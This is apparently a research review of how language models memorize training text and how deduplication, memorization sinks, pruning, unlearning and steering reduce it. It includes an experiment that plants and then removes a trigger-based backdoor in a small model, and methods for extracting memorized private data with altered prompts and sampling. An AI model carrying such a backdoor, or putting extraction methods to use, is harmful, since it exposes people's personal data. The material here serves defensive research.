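Disabling any neurons can do some harm, so the random sets are needed to estimate how much of an effect comes from general damage. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories, 1.1% of the total, changed the category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%.

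The recited and recollected passages would also have to be similar in subject. If most of the recited passages were licenses and most of the recollected ones were Bible verses, the test might find neurons for legal and religious language, as the interference between related texts in Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests. Near-copies could also hide a real difference, because a rare version of a famous verse would probably share neurons with the common version even if the model stored truly rare text elsewhere. The recollection sample should therefore include a separate group of passages with few fuzzy duplicates.

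The same experiment, with more groups, could test the threshold that Prashanth and colleagues chose. Researchers could rank the neurons for passages with two, five, six, 50 and 1,000 copies, and compare each set with the set for the most duplicated text. A gradual decline in overlap from 1,000 copies to two would suggest that five is an arbitrary dividing line between recitation and recollection. A sudden drop between six copies and five would be the first evidence from inside the model that the boundary is real.

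## Preventing each kind before and during training

A developer can reduce memorization by changing the training data or the training method, without knowing which neurons store a passage. The usual method is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. It should mainly reduce recitation, since that kind is defined by how many copies of a text are in the training data. But no study seems to have counted the three kinds with and without deduplication, so much of what follows about each kind is inference.

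### Exact deduplication

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) presents two methods for removing duplicates. The exact method removes strings of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once. It finds them by sorting the text, because comparing every position in a large dataset with every other would take far too long.

1. Join all the documents into one long text.
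2. List every suffix, which is the text from a given position to the end, and sort the suffixes alphabetically.
3. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list. If both start with the same 50 tokens or more, that string occurs at both positions.
4. Delete the string from one of the two documents.

For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so that string occurs twice in the word. Sorting puts suffixes that start with the same string next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds the repeats.

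This method removes a repeated string wherever it occurs in a document. In C4, a large collection of web pages, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times, and 7.18% of all tokens belonged to repeated strings. Repeated passages of 32 to 49 tokens are long enough to count as recitation but too short for the method to remove.

### Approximate deduplication

The approximate method compares whole documents and removes those that are nearly the same. It represents each document by its set of 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive words, and measures the overlap between two sets by the Jaccard index:

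J = number of 5-grams in both documents / number of different 5-grams in either

Calculating J for every pair would again take too long. A technique called MinHash turns each 5-gram into a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature. Similar documents tend to have similar signatures. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the chance that the program flags a pair is

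1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that the program flags a pair is below 0.1% for J = 0.5, about 30% for J = 0.7 and 99.5% for J = 0.8. For each flagged pair, the program then counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. The two count as duplicates if that number is less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

This method catches pages that differ only in a few details. For example, C4 contains an advertisement for flights from Canada to Switzerland and an otherwise matching one for flights from the USA to Croatia.

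To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a string of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Approximate deduplication | 0.189% | 0.264% |
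| Exact deduplication | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass, both methods had reduced copying by a factor of ten or more. Most of the reduction was probably in recitation, because a model that writes without a prompt is most likely to produce text it has trained on very often. But Lee and colleagues did not sort the copied text by kind. They also found that, even in the models trained on deduplicated data, prompts from passages with duplicates in the original data led to more copying than prompts from unique passages. They suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed.

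### Why so much recitation remains in Pythia

Deduplication had a much smaller effect on Pythia. Biderman and colleagues report that the 12B model trained on the original Pile memorized 1.62% of its training sequences. Based on counts by Prashanth and colleagues, the figure for the deduplicated version is 1.28%, about a fifth lower. This difference may exaggerate the change in the model, because deleting a copy from the training data also removes it from the text that the researchers test. Nobody knows how much of the difference is recitation, because there is no count by kind for the original version.

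Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half pass through the deduplicated data may have offset some of the benefit. That pass repeated about 45% of the documents, although *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that its sequences were not necessarily the same. In the C4 experiment, a full second pass through the approximately deduplicated data increased copying by 40%, which is far too little to turn a tenfold reduction into a reduction of a fifth.

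A better explanation is that Biderman and colleagues removed duplicates only at the document level, using MinHash with a Jaccard index threshold of 0.87. Suppose two programs each contain 1,000 different 5-grams, and 200 of these come from the same license notice. Their Jaccard index is 200/1,800, or 0.11, so both stay in the data, including the license. They would need to share about 930 5-grams to reach the threshold. Text that recurs in otherwise different documents therefore stays in the data, which is how the 12B model could still recite 1.57 million sequences.

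The approximate method worked much better on C4, although it also compares whole documents. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs and code, so more of the remaining repetition may have been near-identical pages. The Pile contains a lot of source code, with its licenses and boilerplate. The two studies also measured memorization differently, one without prompts and the other with them.

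Searching for near-duplicate documents can miss a lot of repetition. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that such a search flagged about 0.7% of web documents on average. A search for long shared strings, limited to documents of more than 6,000 characters, found that 21.67% of the data was duplicated. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of documents and the second a share of bytes, but the gap is large. Some developers therefore use both methods. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a pipeline that first removes near-duplicate documents and then removes any string of a set length that occurs more than once in the whole collection.

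### What deduplication leaves in place

Even the two methods together miss some repeated text.

| Repeated text | Exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|
| The same license in different programs | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Pages that differ only in place names | Removes only unchanged runs of 50 tokens or more | Removes them |
| A Bible verse quoted from different translations in different sermons | Leaves it | Leaves it |

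The verse survives deduplication because its copies are fuzzy duplicates inside different documents. Changing a few tokens is enough to hide a copy from a search for exact repeats. Shilov and colleagues divided 100-token sequences into four equal parts and replaced one token in each. This leaves no unchanged run longer than 48 tokens, so a search for 50-token repeats misses them, yet the models memorized these sequences almost as well as exact copies. Many recollected passages seem to be fuzzy duplicates too, so deduplication may do little to prevent them.

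Deduplication should hardly change the reconstruction of templates such as numbered lists, unless it removes so many lists that the model no longer learns the pattern. Even if it removes every copy of a particular list, the model can still learn to count from other lists.

Exact deduplication has no effect on a passage that occurs only once, but recollected passages can have up to five copies, which it could reduce to one. This might help more than one would expect from so few copies, since extra copies seem to matter most in this range and models rarely memorize ordinary text from a single exposure.

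### Masking gradients

Removing repeated text is a disadvantage if the repetition is useful, for example when a developer has only a little good text on a subject and wants the model to train on it several times. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) looked for a way to keep the repeated text in training but store the memory of it in neurons that the developer can delete afterwards.

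They first tried to force the separation by masking gradients. They trained a model of about 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times each. They divided the neurons in every MLP block into memorization neurons and general neurons. The repeated stories could update only the memorization neurons' weights, and the other stories could update only the general neurons' weights.

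This failed in two ways. The model learned slowly and predicted new stories significantly worse than an ordinary model, even with all its neurons in place. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, even though those stories contained useful examples of English. Deleting the memorization neurons made the model's predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on.

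The second failure occurs because the deleted neurons stayed active while the model trained on everything else, even though only the repeated stories had ever changed them. Suppose the correct output for some input is 10 and the memorization neurons contribute 3. Training then adjusts the general neurons to contribute 7, so deleting the memorization neurons leaves an output of 7. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

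They also prove a version of this for a simple linear network. Let N be the number of updates since the memorization neurons last changed, γ the learning rate (which sets the size of each update), and c the smallest similarity between any two training examples. For an input x, the output after deletion differs from that of a model that never trained on the repeated example by at least

N × γ × (1 − γ)^N × c² × ‖x‖

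Ghosal and colleagues say their analysis predicts that co-adaptation increases with further training. Their formula supports this only for about 1/γ updates, or 1,000 if γ is 0.001, after which its value shrinks toward zero. That value is a lower limit on the difference, so the real difference may keep growing, but the evidence for that comes from the experiment, not the proof.

### Memorization sinks

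Their own method lets every story train most of the network and gives each story a fixed set of additional neurons.

1. In each MLP block, 70% of the neurons are shared and always active. The other 30% form a pool of sink neurons.
2. Every training sequence has an identifier, which determines the 30% of the pool that is active for it. All copies of a sequence have the same identifier and so activate the same sinks.
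3. During training, the shared neurons and the active sinks learn together.
4. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

Each block has 4,096 neurons, of which about 2,870 are shared and 1,230 are sinks. Roughly 370 of the sinks are active for any one story. There are far fewer sinks than stories, so different stories use some of the same ones.

The method relies on forgetting. Between two exposures to a repeated story, updates from other text partly erase what the shared neurons stored from it. Eichin and colleagues observed similar erosion of recited passages in Pythia. A sink neuron loses less because it is inactive for most other stories. When the story comes up again, its sink neurons already predict much of it, so the shared neurons have less to memorize. The shared neurons also can't learn to depend on any particular sink neuron, because each one is usually switched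 off.

With the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the repeated stories, and better than an ordinary model that was not. Much of its memorization of the repeated stories was gone, but not all. Its loss on them was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, while an ordinary model trained on them had a loss close to zero. If the model that had not memorized them had a loss of 1.5, for example, the model without sinks would have a loss of 1.0, a perplexity of 2.7 instead of 4.5.

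Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens. The data was mostly general web text, with a small amount of repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models trained on each story only once.

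These results are promising but small in scale. The study measured loss, so it doesn't show how many passages would still pass the extraction test. The researchers leave testing against deliberate extraction attacks to future work. The method also requires knowing which sequences are copies of each other. It tolerated wrong identifiers in up to 10% of cases but worked much less well at 50%. Fuzzy duplicates could be a problem here too, because a search that misses them would give them different identifiers.

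Ghosal and colleagues tested the method only on recitation. All the text they tried to isolate was ordinary prose with many exact copies. They used random strings of tokens in a separate test of removing memories from finished models, but those also had 128 copies. They did not test numbered lists or passages with one to five copies. A model would probably keep its ability to count in the shared neurons, because many different sequences train that ability. A rare passage also has its own set of sinks, but so few exposures leave little time for its memory to build up there.

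### The choice for each kind

For **recitation**, the evidence favors removing both near-identical documents and long repeated strings. Lee and colleagues found that this never worsened perplexity on new text and sometimes lowered it by up to 10%, with datasets up to 19% smaller. Biderman and colleagues saw neither clear benefit nor clear harm to Pythia's general performance. One drawback is that credits and source notes are often repeated, so deduplication may delete an attribution but keep the text it belongs to. A developer may also want the model to know famous quotations word for word. If extra copies hardly matter beyond five, as Prashanth and colleagues concluded, reducing a passage from 1,000 copies to 50 would achieve little, and a developer would have to remove nearly all of them. Memorization sinks are an alternative where repetition is valuable, but there is much less evidence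 for them.

**Reconstruction** is probably not worth preventing. It accounts for only 2.9% of what the 12B model memorized, and preventing it would mean making the model worse at continuing simple patterns. That drawback is inferred from how reconstruction is defined, since no study seems to have tried to prevent it.

**Recollection** is the hardest to prevent, and for private information the safest approach is to keep the text out of the training data, though Biderman and colleagues point out that filters miss some personal details. Another option is differential privacy, a training method that strictly limits how much any single example can change the model. It should suit truly rare text well, but Biderman and colleagues report that it is unpopular with developers because it has harmed performance in pretraining.

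A developer could also train a smaller model first and check whether it memorizes the sensitive passages. On the deduplicated data, the 6.9B model memorized 80.7% of the sequences that the 12B model memorized, while the 70M model memorized only 21.8%. The counts by kind suggest that this check works worst for recollection. The 70M model memorized so little rare text that testing it could have identified at most 7.4% of the passages the 12B model recollected, compared with at most 23% of those it recited. Testing the large model early in training is not much safer, because almost half of the passages it memorizes from the first 16% of the data become extractable only later.

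## Removing memorized text from a trained model

Developers often discover what a model has memorized only after training it, when retraining without that text would be too expensive. They can try unlearning, which changes the model's parameters so that it no longer reproduces chosen text. Another approach leaves the parameters unchanged and corrects the model's internal vectors as it generates text. Either method can stop the output without erasing the stored information, and how much that matters depends on the kind of memorization.

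### What removal should achieve for each kind

The aims in this part are an argument from the definitions of the three kinds. The measured results come after it.

Developers may want to remove some cases of **recitation** and keep others. A programmer wants the Apache License word for word, because a changed word could change its legal meaning, and someone who asks for a Bible verse wants the exact wording. Song lyrics may have just as many copies in the training data, but their publisher may want the model to stop producing them. Developers therefore can't use the number of copies to decide what to remove. They have to list the unwanted text and check that the model can still recite similar text. If other courts follow the Munich judgment, under which memorized lyrics in a model count as a reproduction, stopping the output may not be enough.

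The case for removing **recollected** text is strongest when it contains personal data. One successful extraction is enough to reveal a phone number, so a low average extraction rate doesn't adequately protect the person it belongs to. Removal should make the text unrecoverable, even by someone who has a copy of the parameters. But many recollected passages are unusual versions of well-known verses or legal rules, and removing those protects nobody.

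When a model produces text by **reconstruction**, there is usually no stored copy to remove. If a model continues 181, 182, 183 by counting, a removal method can stop it only by blocking that particular sequence or by damaging the model's ability to count. Developers should therefore not target templated text for removal unless the numbers in it are sensitive.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a passage. Gradient ascent goes the other way:

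new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the passage

The developer repeats this step until the model no longer completes the passage. The loss on a token with probability p is −ln p, which has no upper limit. It is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, 0.7 at 0.5 and 6.9 at 0.001. Greedy extraction fails once a single token in the passage is no longer the most probable one, but gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of all the tokens, and other text depends on the same parameters.

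Gradient difference raises the loss on the text to remove and lowers it on text the model should keep, which limits the damage. Sparse fine-tuning, which Stoehr and colleagues used on GPT-Neo, changes only the small share of weights with the largest gradients.

### Pruning neurons and single weights

Pruning uses ablation to remove memorized text. The developer ranks neurons or weights by how much the memorized passages depend on them, then sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. A neuron in Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights. Pruning the whole neuron removes its response to every text, while pruning a few of its weights can leave most of its function intact.

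*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorization. Three were regularizers, which change the training itself, three trained the model further on clean data, and eleven pruned neurons or weights. Regularizers were slow and unreliable in the small test models. Further training on clean data worked, but either took a long time or harmed the model. Eight of the pruning methods were practical for Pythia.

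Among the neuron methods, Activations selects neurons by how active they are on the memorized text, and Hard Concrete, described earlier, learns which neurons to switch off. Among the weight methods, Greedy searches step by step for weights that correspond to the memorized passages, while Durable removes the weights with the largest gradients in each layer. Subnet trains a mask, a yes-or-no choice for every weight, to find a small set of weights responsible for the memorized text, then deletes those weights. BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing weights that the model also needs for other text.

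The target passages came from the study by Chang and colleagues, who collected them from Pythia 6.9B. The table shows most of the results for the fully trained models.

| Method | Removes | Memorized, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Memorized, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B | Time, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming | Neurons | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 s |
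| Activations | Neurons | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 s |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 s |
| Greedy | Weights | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Durable | Weights | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 | 10 s |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 min |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 min |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight-based methods remove memorization better than neuron-based ones. The table supports this for the amount removed, but most of the weight-based methods also did more harm to the model's general predictions. Greedy left only 1.4% of the memorized passages in the larger model but raised perplexity by 78%. BalancedSubnet clearly did best overall, raising perplexity by 17% in the larger model and 5% in the smaller one. Its advantage may come more from its penalty for harming other text than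 from working on single weights, since Subnet has no such penalty and raised perplexity much more. A fair comparison would use a neuron-based method with a similar penalty.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026), a later paper discussed below for its own method, reports very different results for BalancedSubnet. In Pythia 6.9B, it reports that BalancedSubnet left 86.7% of the passages memorized, with a perplexity of 17.2, lower than the unedited model's. The reported run time, 233.42 seconds, matches that in the original paper to the hundredth of a second, so the row may combine old and new results. For Pythia 2.8B, the later paper reports 5.9% memorized at a perplexity of 31.5. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or one of the tables contains an error.

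### Removing exceptions while keeping the rule

Nobody seems to have checked what these methods do to Pythia's ability to continue a template. The closest test is in the same study, where Sakarvadia and colleagues trained some small models only on number sequences that follow a rule, after altering a few of the sequences to break it. For example, they might change the 12 in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 to 11. A model that has memorized this exception writes 11, and removal should make it write 12 instead.

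In a four-layer model whose rule combined multiplication, addition and a remainder, BalancedSubnet reduced the share of memorized exceptions from 34.7% to 0.1%. Accuracy on new sequences fell only from 97.0% to 96.1%. The Activations method removed all the exceptions, but accuracy fell to 87.4%.

The difference was larger when the researchers inserted a backdoor by training the model to repeat one fixed number after a trigger. Subnet removed nearly all of this behavior but reduced accuracy to 61.6%, while accuracy stayed at 96.8% with BalancedSubnet. So a method can remove memorized text and leave a rule intact, at least in a tiny model trained on one kind of sequence, but a poorly chosen method can badly damage the rule. These tests targeted exceptions to the rule, and removing ordinary sequences that follow it would have meant removing the rule itself.

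### Edits that need no list of targets

All the pruning methods above need examples of the text to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorized text without such examples by using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of the loss in OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens, then deleted the flattest directions from MLP weight matrices. A direction that matters for only one text looks almost flat on average, and that text may well be memorized. For example, if moving the weights in one direction raises the loss by 1 on a single text out of 10,000 and has no effect on the rest, the average increase is 0.0001. Moving them in a direction that raises the loss by 0.05 on every text gives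 an average increase of 0.05.

The edit suppressed memorized text outside BalancedSubnet's list of targets much more effectively than BalancedSubnet did, with lower perplexity. The model became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or answering questions from a supplied text. The loss of arithmetic ability suggests that the edit might also harm reconstruction, since a model has to add to continue a price list in steps of ten dollars. The method might also suit recollection better than recitation, because a license with thousands of copies could appear repeatedly in the 20 million tokens, which would make the directions used to recite it look less flat. Neither possibility has been tested yet.

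Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed attention heads by training an on-off switch for every head, with penalties for keeping heads on and for raising the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. The training switched off 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B, and the model then completed only 2,875 of 20,000 memorized passages. Pythia 6.9B, with 374 heads off, completed 3,500. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32 in the smaller model and from 6.90 to 6.73 in the larger.

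Those perplexities were measured on the same collection of articles that guided the choice of heads, so they are weak evidence of performance on code, scripture or numbered lists. Switching off the same number of heads at random left 4,326 passages extractable in the smaller model and 4,751 in the larger, and more than doubled perplexity. Exact extraction is easy to disrupt, so a low count alone is poor evidence of precise removal.

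### Steering only where a probe fires

Zhang and colleagues leave the parameters unchanged. Their method, gated subspace steering, corrects the model's internal vectors at some positions and leaves the others alone. To decide where correction is needed, they compare the model with a reference model that predicts the same sort of text competently but has had less exposure to the passage. For Pythia, the reference was an early checkpoint of the same model. The signal for token t is

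ωₜ = ln(probability from the model) − ln(probability from the reference)

where both probabilities depend on the tokens before t. Their example is a training passage that contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". The probabilities in this table are invented, and the number is split into three tokens for simplicity.

| Token | Model | Reference | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
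| 555 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| - | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0142 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9.16 |

The signal shows which of the four tokens the model has memorized, whereas the model's confidence is high for all four. Any competent model assigns high probability to "is" after "phone number", but only one trained on the passage assigns high probability to "0142", which contributes 84% of the total.

The reference would be inconvenient to run every time someone uses the model, so the researchers use it only to prepare the correction.

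1. Run both models on training passages, and separate the tokens with a positive signal from the rest.
2. At one chosen layer, record the vector h at each position and the gradient, which shows how changing h would affect the model's probability for the high-signal tokens.
3. From these, calculate two directions. The probe u should respond strongly at high-signal positions, and a move along the steer v should change the probability of the tokens there.
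4. Choose a threshold, for example one that the probe exceeds at 10% of positions in a sample of text.
5. While the model writes, calculate the probe's response s = u · h at every position. If its size is above the threshold, replace h with h − β × s × v, where β sets the strength. Otherwise leave h as it is.

With a threshold of 3 and a β of 0.5, a response of 4 would subtract 2v from the vector, while a response of 2 would change nothing. The calculation in step 3 uses a standard matrix factorization and needs no training. (On Pythia, the researchers used a variant in which the size of the correction depends on how far the response exceeds the threshold.)

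Steering reduced memorization in Pythia 6.9B from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. In Pythia 2.8B, memorization fell from 52.9% to 6.9% and perplexity rose from 21.8 to 28.3. If the original figures for BalancedSubnet are right, it removed about as much memorization with a far smaller rise in perplexity. Steering is quick to apply and easy to switch off, but it leaves the memorized text in the parameters. It might suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers and wants to stop it from printing lyrics, but it doesn't protect a person whose details are in a model that anyone can download.

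One of the experiments comes close to comparing recollection with recitation. Zhang and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on data that included one, three or eight copies of each of 100 fictional customer records. The one-copy model reproduced no complete records, the three-copy model reproduced 77% and the eight-copy model reproduced all of them. Strong steering reduced extraction to 1% in the three-copy model, but only to 84% in the eight-copy model. It also cut accuracy on math problems from 61% to 22% in the three-copy model and from 60% to 47% in the eight-copy model.

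The taxonomy's threshold for recitation is six copies, which falls between three and eight, and the text with eight copies was harder to suppress. But training went through the data six times, so the model trained on even the three-copy records 18 times. The steering directions also differed between the models and did very different amounts of damage. The result is equally consistent with suppression getting gradually harder as repetition increases and with there being two separate kinds of memorization.

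### Remembered and predictable tokens in one passage

The taxonomy gives a whole passage one label, although a passage can contain both remembered and predictable tokens. The earlier invented line, "width 40 height 25 width 61 height 8 width", passes the template test and so counts as reconstruction if a model completes it. A signal computed for each token could separate the two kinds. A reference model should predict the repeated words about as well as the model itself but assign low probability to the numbers 61 and 8, so the signal would be near zero for the words and high for the numbers.

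Some evidence suggests that the signal can make this distinction. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with and without certain inserted sequences to find the tokens whose probability had risen most because of that training. Signals from Pythia 2.8B identified these tokens in Pythia 6.9B with an AUC of 0.95, while the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also ran a small exploratory test on predictable text that the model had not trained on. With each measure set to detect 90% of the exposed text, confidence wrongly flagged 16.5% of this unexposed text and the signal flagged none.

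The choice of reference model matters a lot, though. An early checkpoint is a worse language model, so the later model will assign many tokens a higher probability simply because it has learned more English or Python. Across the settings they measured, between 47% and 94% of all tokens had a positive signal. If the early checkpoint also counts less reliably, the next number in an ordinary list will look memorized. A better reference would be equally capable but trained without the passage, like the control models Huang and colleagues made.

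Recitation causes the opposite problem. Almost any competent reference will have trained on the Apache License or the Psalms, so both models will predict the text well and the signal will be close to zero, even though both have memorized it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually exposed the reference to the passages, and the signal's AUC for identifying memorized sequences fell from 0.92 to 0.49. The method therefore seems best suited to finding the remembered parts of rare text when the reference can also count and copy patterns. No one seems to have tried it on passages labeled by the three kinds of memorization.

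### Changing the prompt

A model that no longer completes a passage from its original prompt may still complete it from a slightly different one. Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo 125M, using memorized passages with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. After applying gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning or neuron pruning, they tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some prompts started later in the text, some included up to 20 tokens of the continuation, and others had a word replaced by a similar one. For each passage, they kept the longest match from any prompt.

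For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the altered ones. Neuron pruning was more robust, with its average match growing from 4 tokens to 14 when the prompt started or ended elsewhere, compared with 19 to 35 for gradient ascent. However, the pruned model often repeated itself when given altered prompts, so part of the method's apparent success came from damage to the model.

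Taking the best of 1,000 attempts is reasonable for private data, since an attacker can also try many prompts. But an attacker who doesn't have the text could not supply 20 tokens of the continuation. A model may also be able to complete some of the passages from such a long start without having trained on them. Running the same prompts through a model that had never trained on the passages would show how much of the 56% came from memory, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

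How much memorized text a model still produces after removal also depends on how it picks its tokens, so a test that uses only greedy decoding can favor the worse method. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, removed passages from OLMo 7B by changing what selected neurons add to the model's vectors, instead of switching the neurons off. With greedy decoding, 14.5% of 634 continuations still came out nearly word for word. When they also used random sampling and beam search (which keeps several candidate continuations at once), for 21 outputs per passage, the figure rose to 24.5%. REVS, an older method, looked slightly better with greedy decoding, at 12.6%, but worse in the full test, at 32.0%.

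Near-copies can also hide a failure to remove text. When Zhang and colleagues applied weak steering to Pythia 2.8B, exact reproduction fell from 53.5% to 24.8% of passages, but outputs that were very close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. A near-copy may be worse than an exact copy if the text is a license, and it is hardly an improvement if the text contains someone's medical details.

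### LACUNA and the location of the stored text

Even a thorough set of prompts cannot show whether the text is gone from the parameters. Checking that requires knowing where the model stored the text, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the location in advance.

The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal data for 1,200 people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When a model trained on text about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change, whereas the ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers then applied several unlearning methods to remove the data of three groups while keeping that of the other three.

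Each method's location score measures whether it changed the right weights. The score is an AUC, here the probability that a random weight from the target groups shows more sign of editing than a random weight from elsewhere. Changing weights without regard to location gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most effective existing method was SimNPO, which trains the model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. It stopped nearly all the unwanted output, but its location score was only 0.515. A simple gradient difference method that was given the locations of the weights to edit scored 0.915.

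Boglioni and colleagues then trained the edited models briefly on personal data about other people and asked for the removed details again, 200 times per person. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods meant to find the relevant parts of the model before editing, returned a large share of the email addresses. Models edited with SimNPO returned some, and those edited using the known location returned the fewest. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the method with the known location. Editing the right weights seems to help, but a poor location score doesn't necessarily mean the data will come back.

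LACUNA also differs from ordinary memorization. Its training text included 1.4 billion tokens of personal data, more than a million per person, not counting question-and-answer pairs. That is far more exposure than a model gets to a phone number that appears twice in its training text. The tests measure recall of facts rather than word-for-word passages, and LACUNA confines the memorized data to a fixed 5% of the weights, which ordinary training doesn't do. A method could do well on LACUNA and still fail on recollected text, whose traces are presumably fainter and may be spread more widely.

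### A test for each kind

No published study seems to have compared removal methods across recitation, reconstruction and recollection. Researchers could make this comparison using the public labels and the Pythia models, and the failures described above suggest what to test.

1. Choose 1,000 memorized passages of each kind from the same model, on similar subjects where possible. Use half of them as targets and keep the other half to see whether the effect spreads.
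2. Apply each method to one kind at a time, and adjust its strength so that perplexity on ordinary text rises by the same amount, for example 5%. Otherwise a method could win by doing more damage.
3. Attempt extraction with the original prompts, with prompts that start or end elsewhere, and with single words replaced. Use sampling as well as greedy decoding, and count near-copies separately. Give the same prompts to a model that has not trained on the passages.
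4. Write new templates that don't occur in the training data, such as a list that starts from an arbitrary six-digit number, and compare the model's success on them before and after the edit.
5. Measure the loss on ordinary prose and code, and separately on sentences that need the same words as the removed text.
6. Train the edited model briefly on other text and repeat the extraction attempts.

The measurement in step 5 is separate because average loss can hide local damage. The edits by Hakimi and colleagues hardly changed OLMo's scores on standard tests, but they spoiled 19% of its correct predictions of the same words in other contexts. Damage can also build up over many requests. After 100 successive edits, perplexity had risen by 1.5 to 108 points, depending on the order of the edits. A developer who receives removal requests one by one can't choose that order.

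For recitation, the test should pair each target with similar text the model should keep. If the targets are lyrics, the controls could be famous out-of-copyright poems. A method that removes both equally well has failed, even if its extraction rate is zero.

For reconstruction, the new templates are the main evidence. Suppose a model completed all the original lists and 95% of the new ones before the edit. If it completes 20% of the original lists and 19% of the new ones afterwards, the edit has damaged its ability to continue patterns. If it completes 20% of the original lists but still completes 95% of the new ones, the edit has blocked particular lists without damaging that ability. This would also suggest that the model had stored something about those lists, which is a reason to doubt their label as reconstruction.

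For recollection, the number of passages tested limits what a good result can prove. If the model reproduces none of 500 test passages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, since at that rate the chance of seeing no reproductions is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. For the 249,733 passages that Pythia 12B recollected, a 0.6% rate would leave about 1,500 still extractable.
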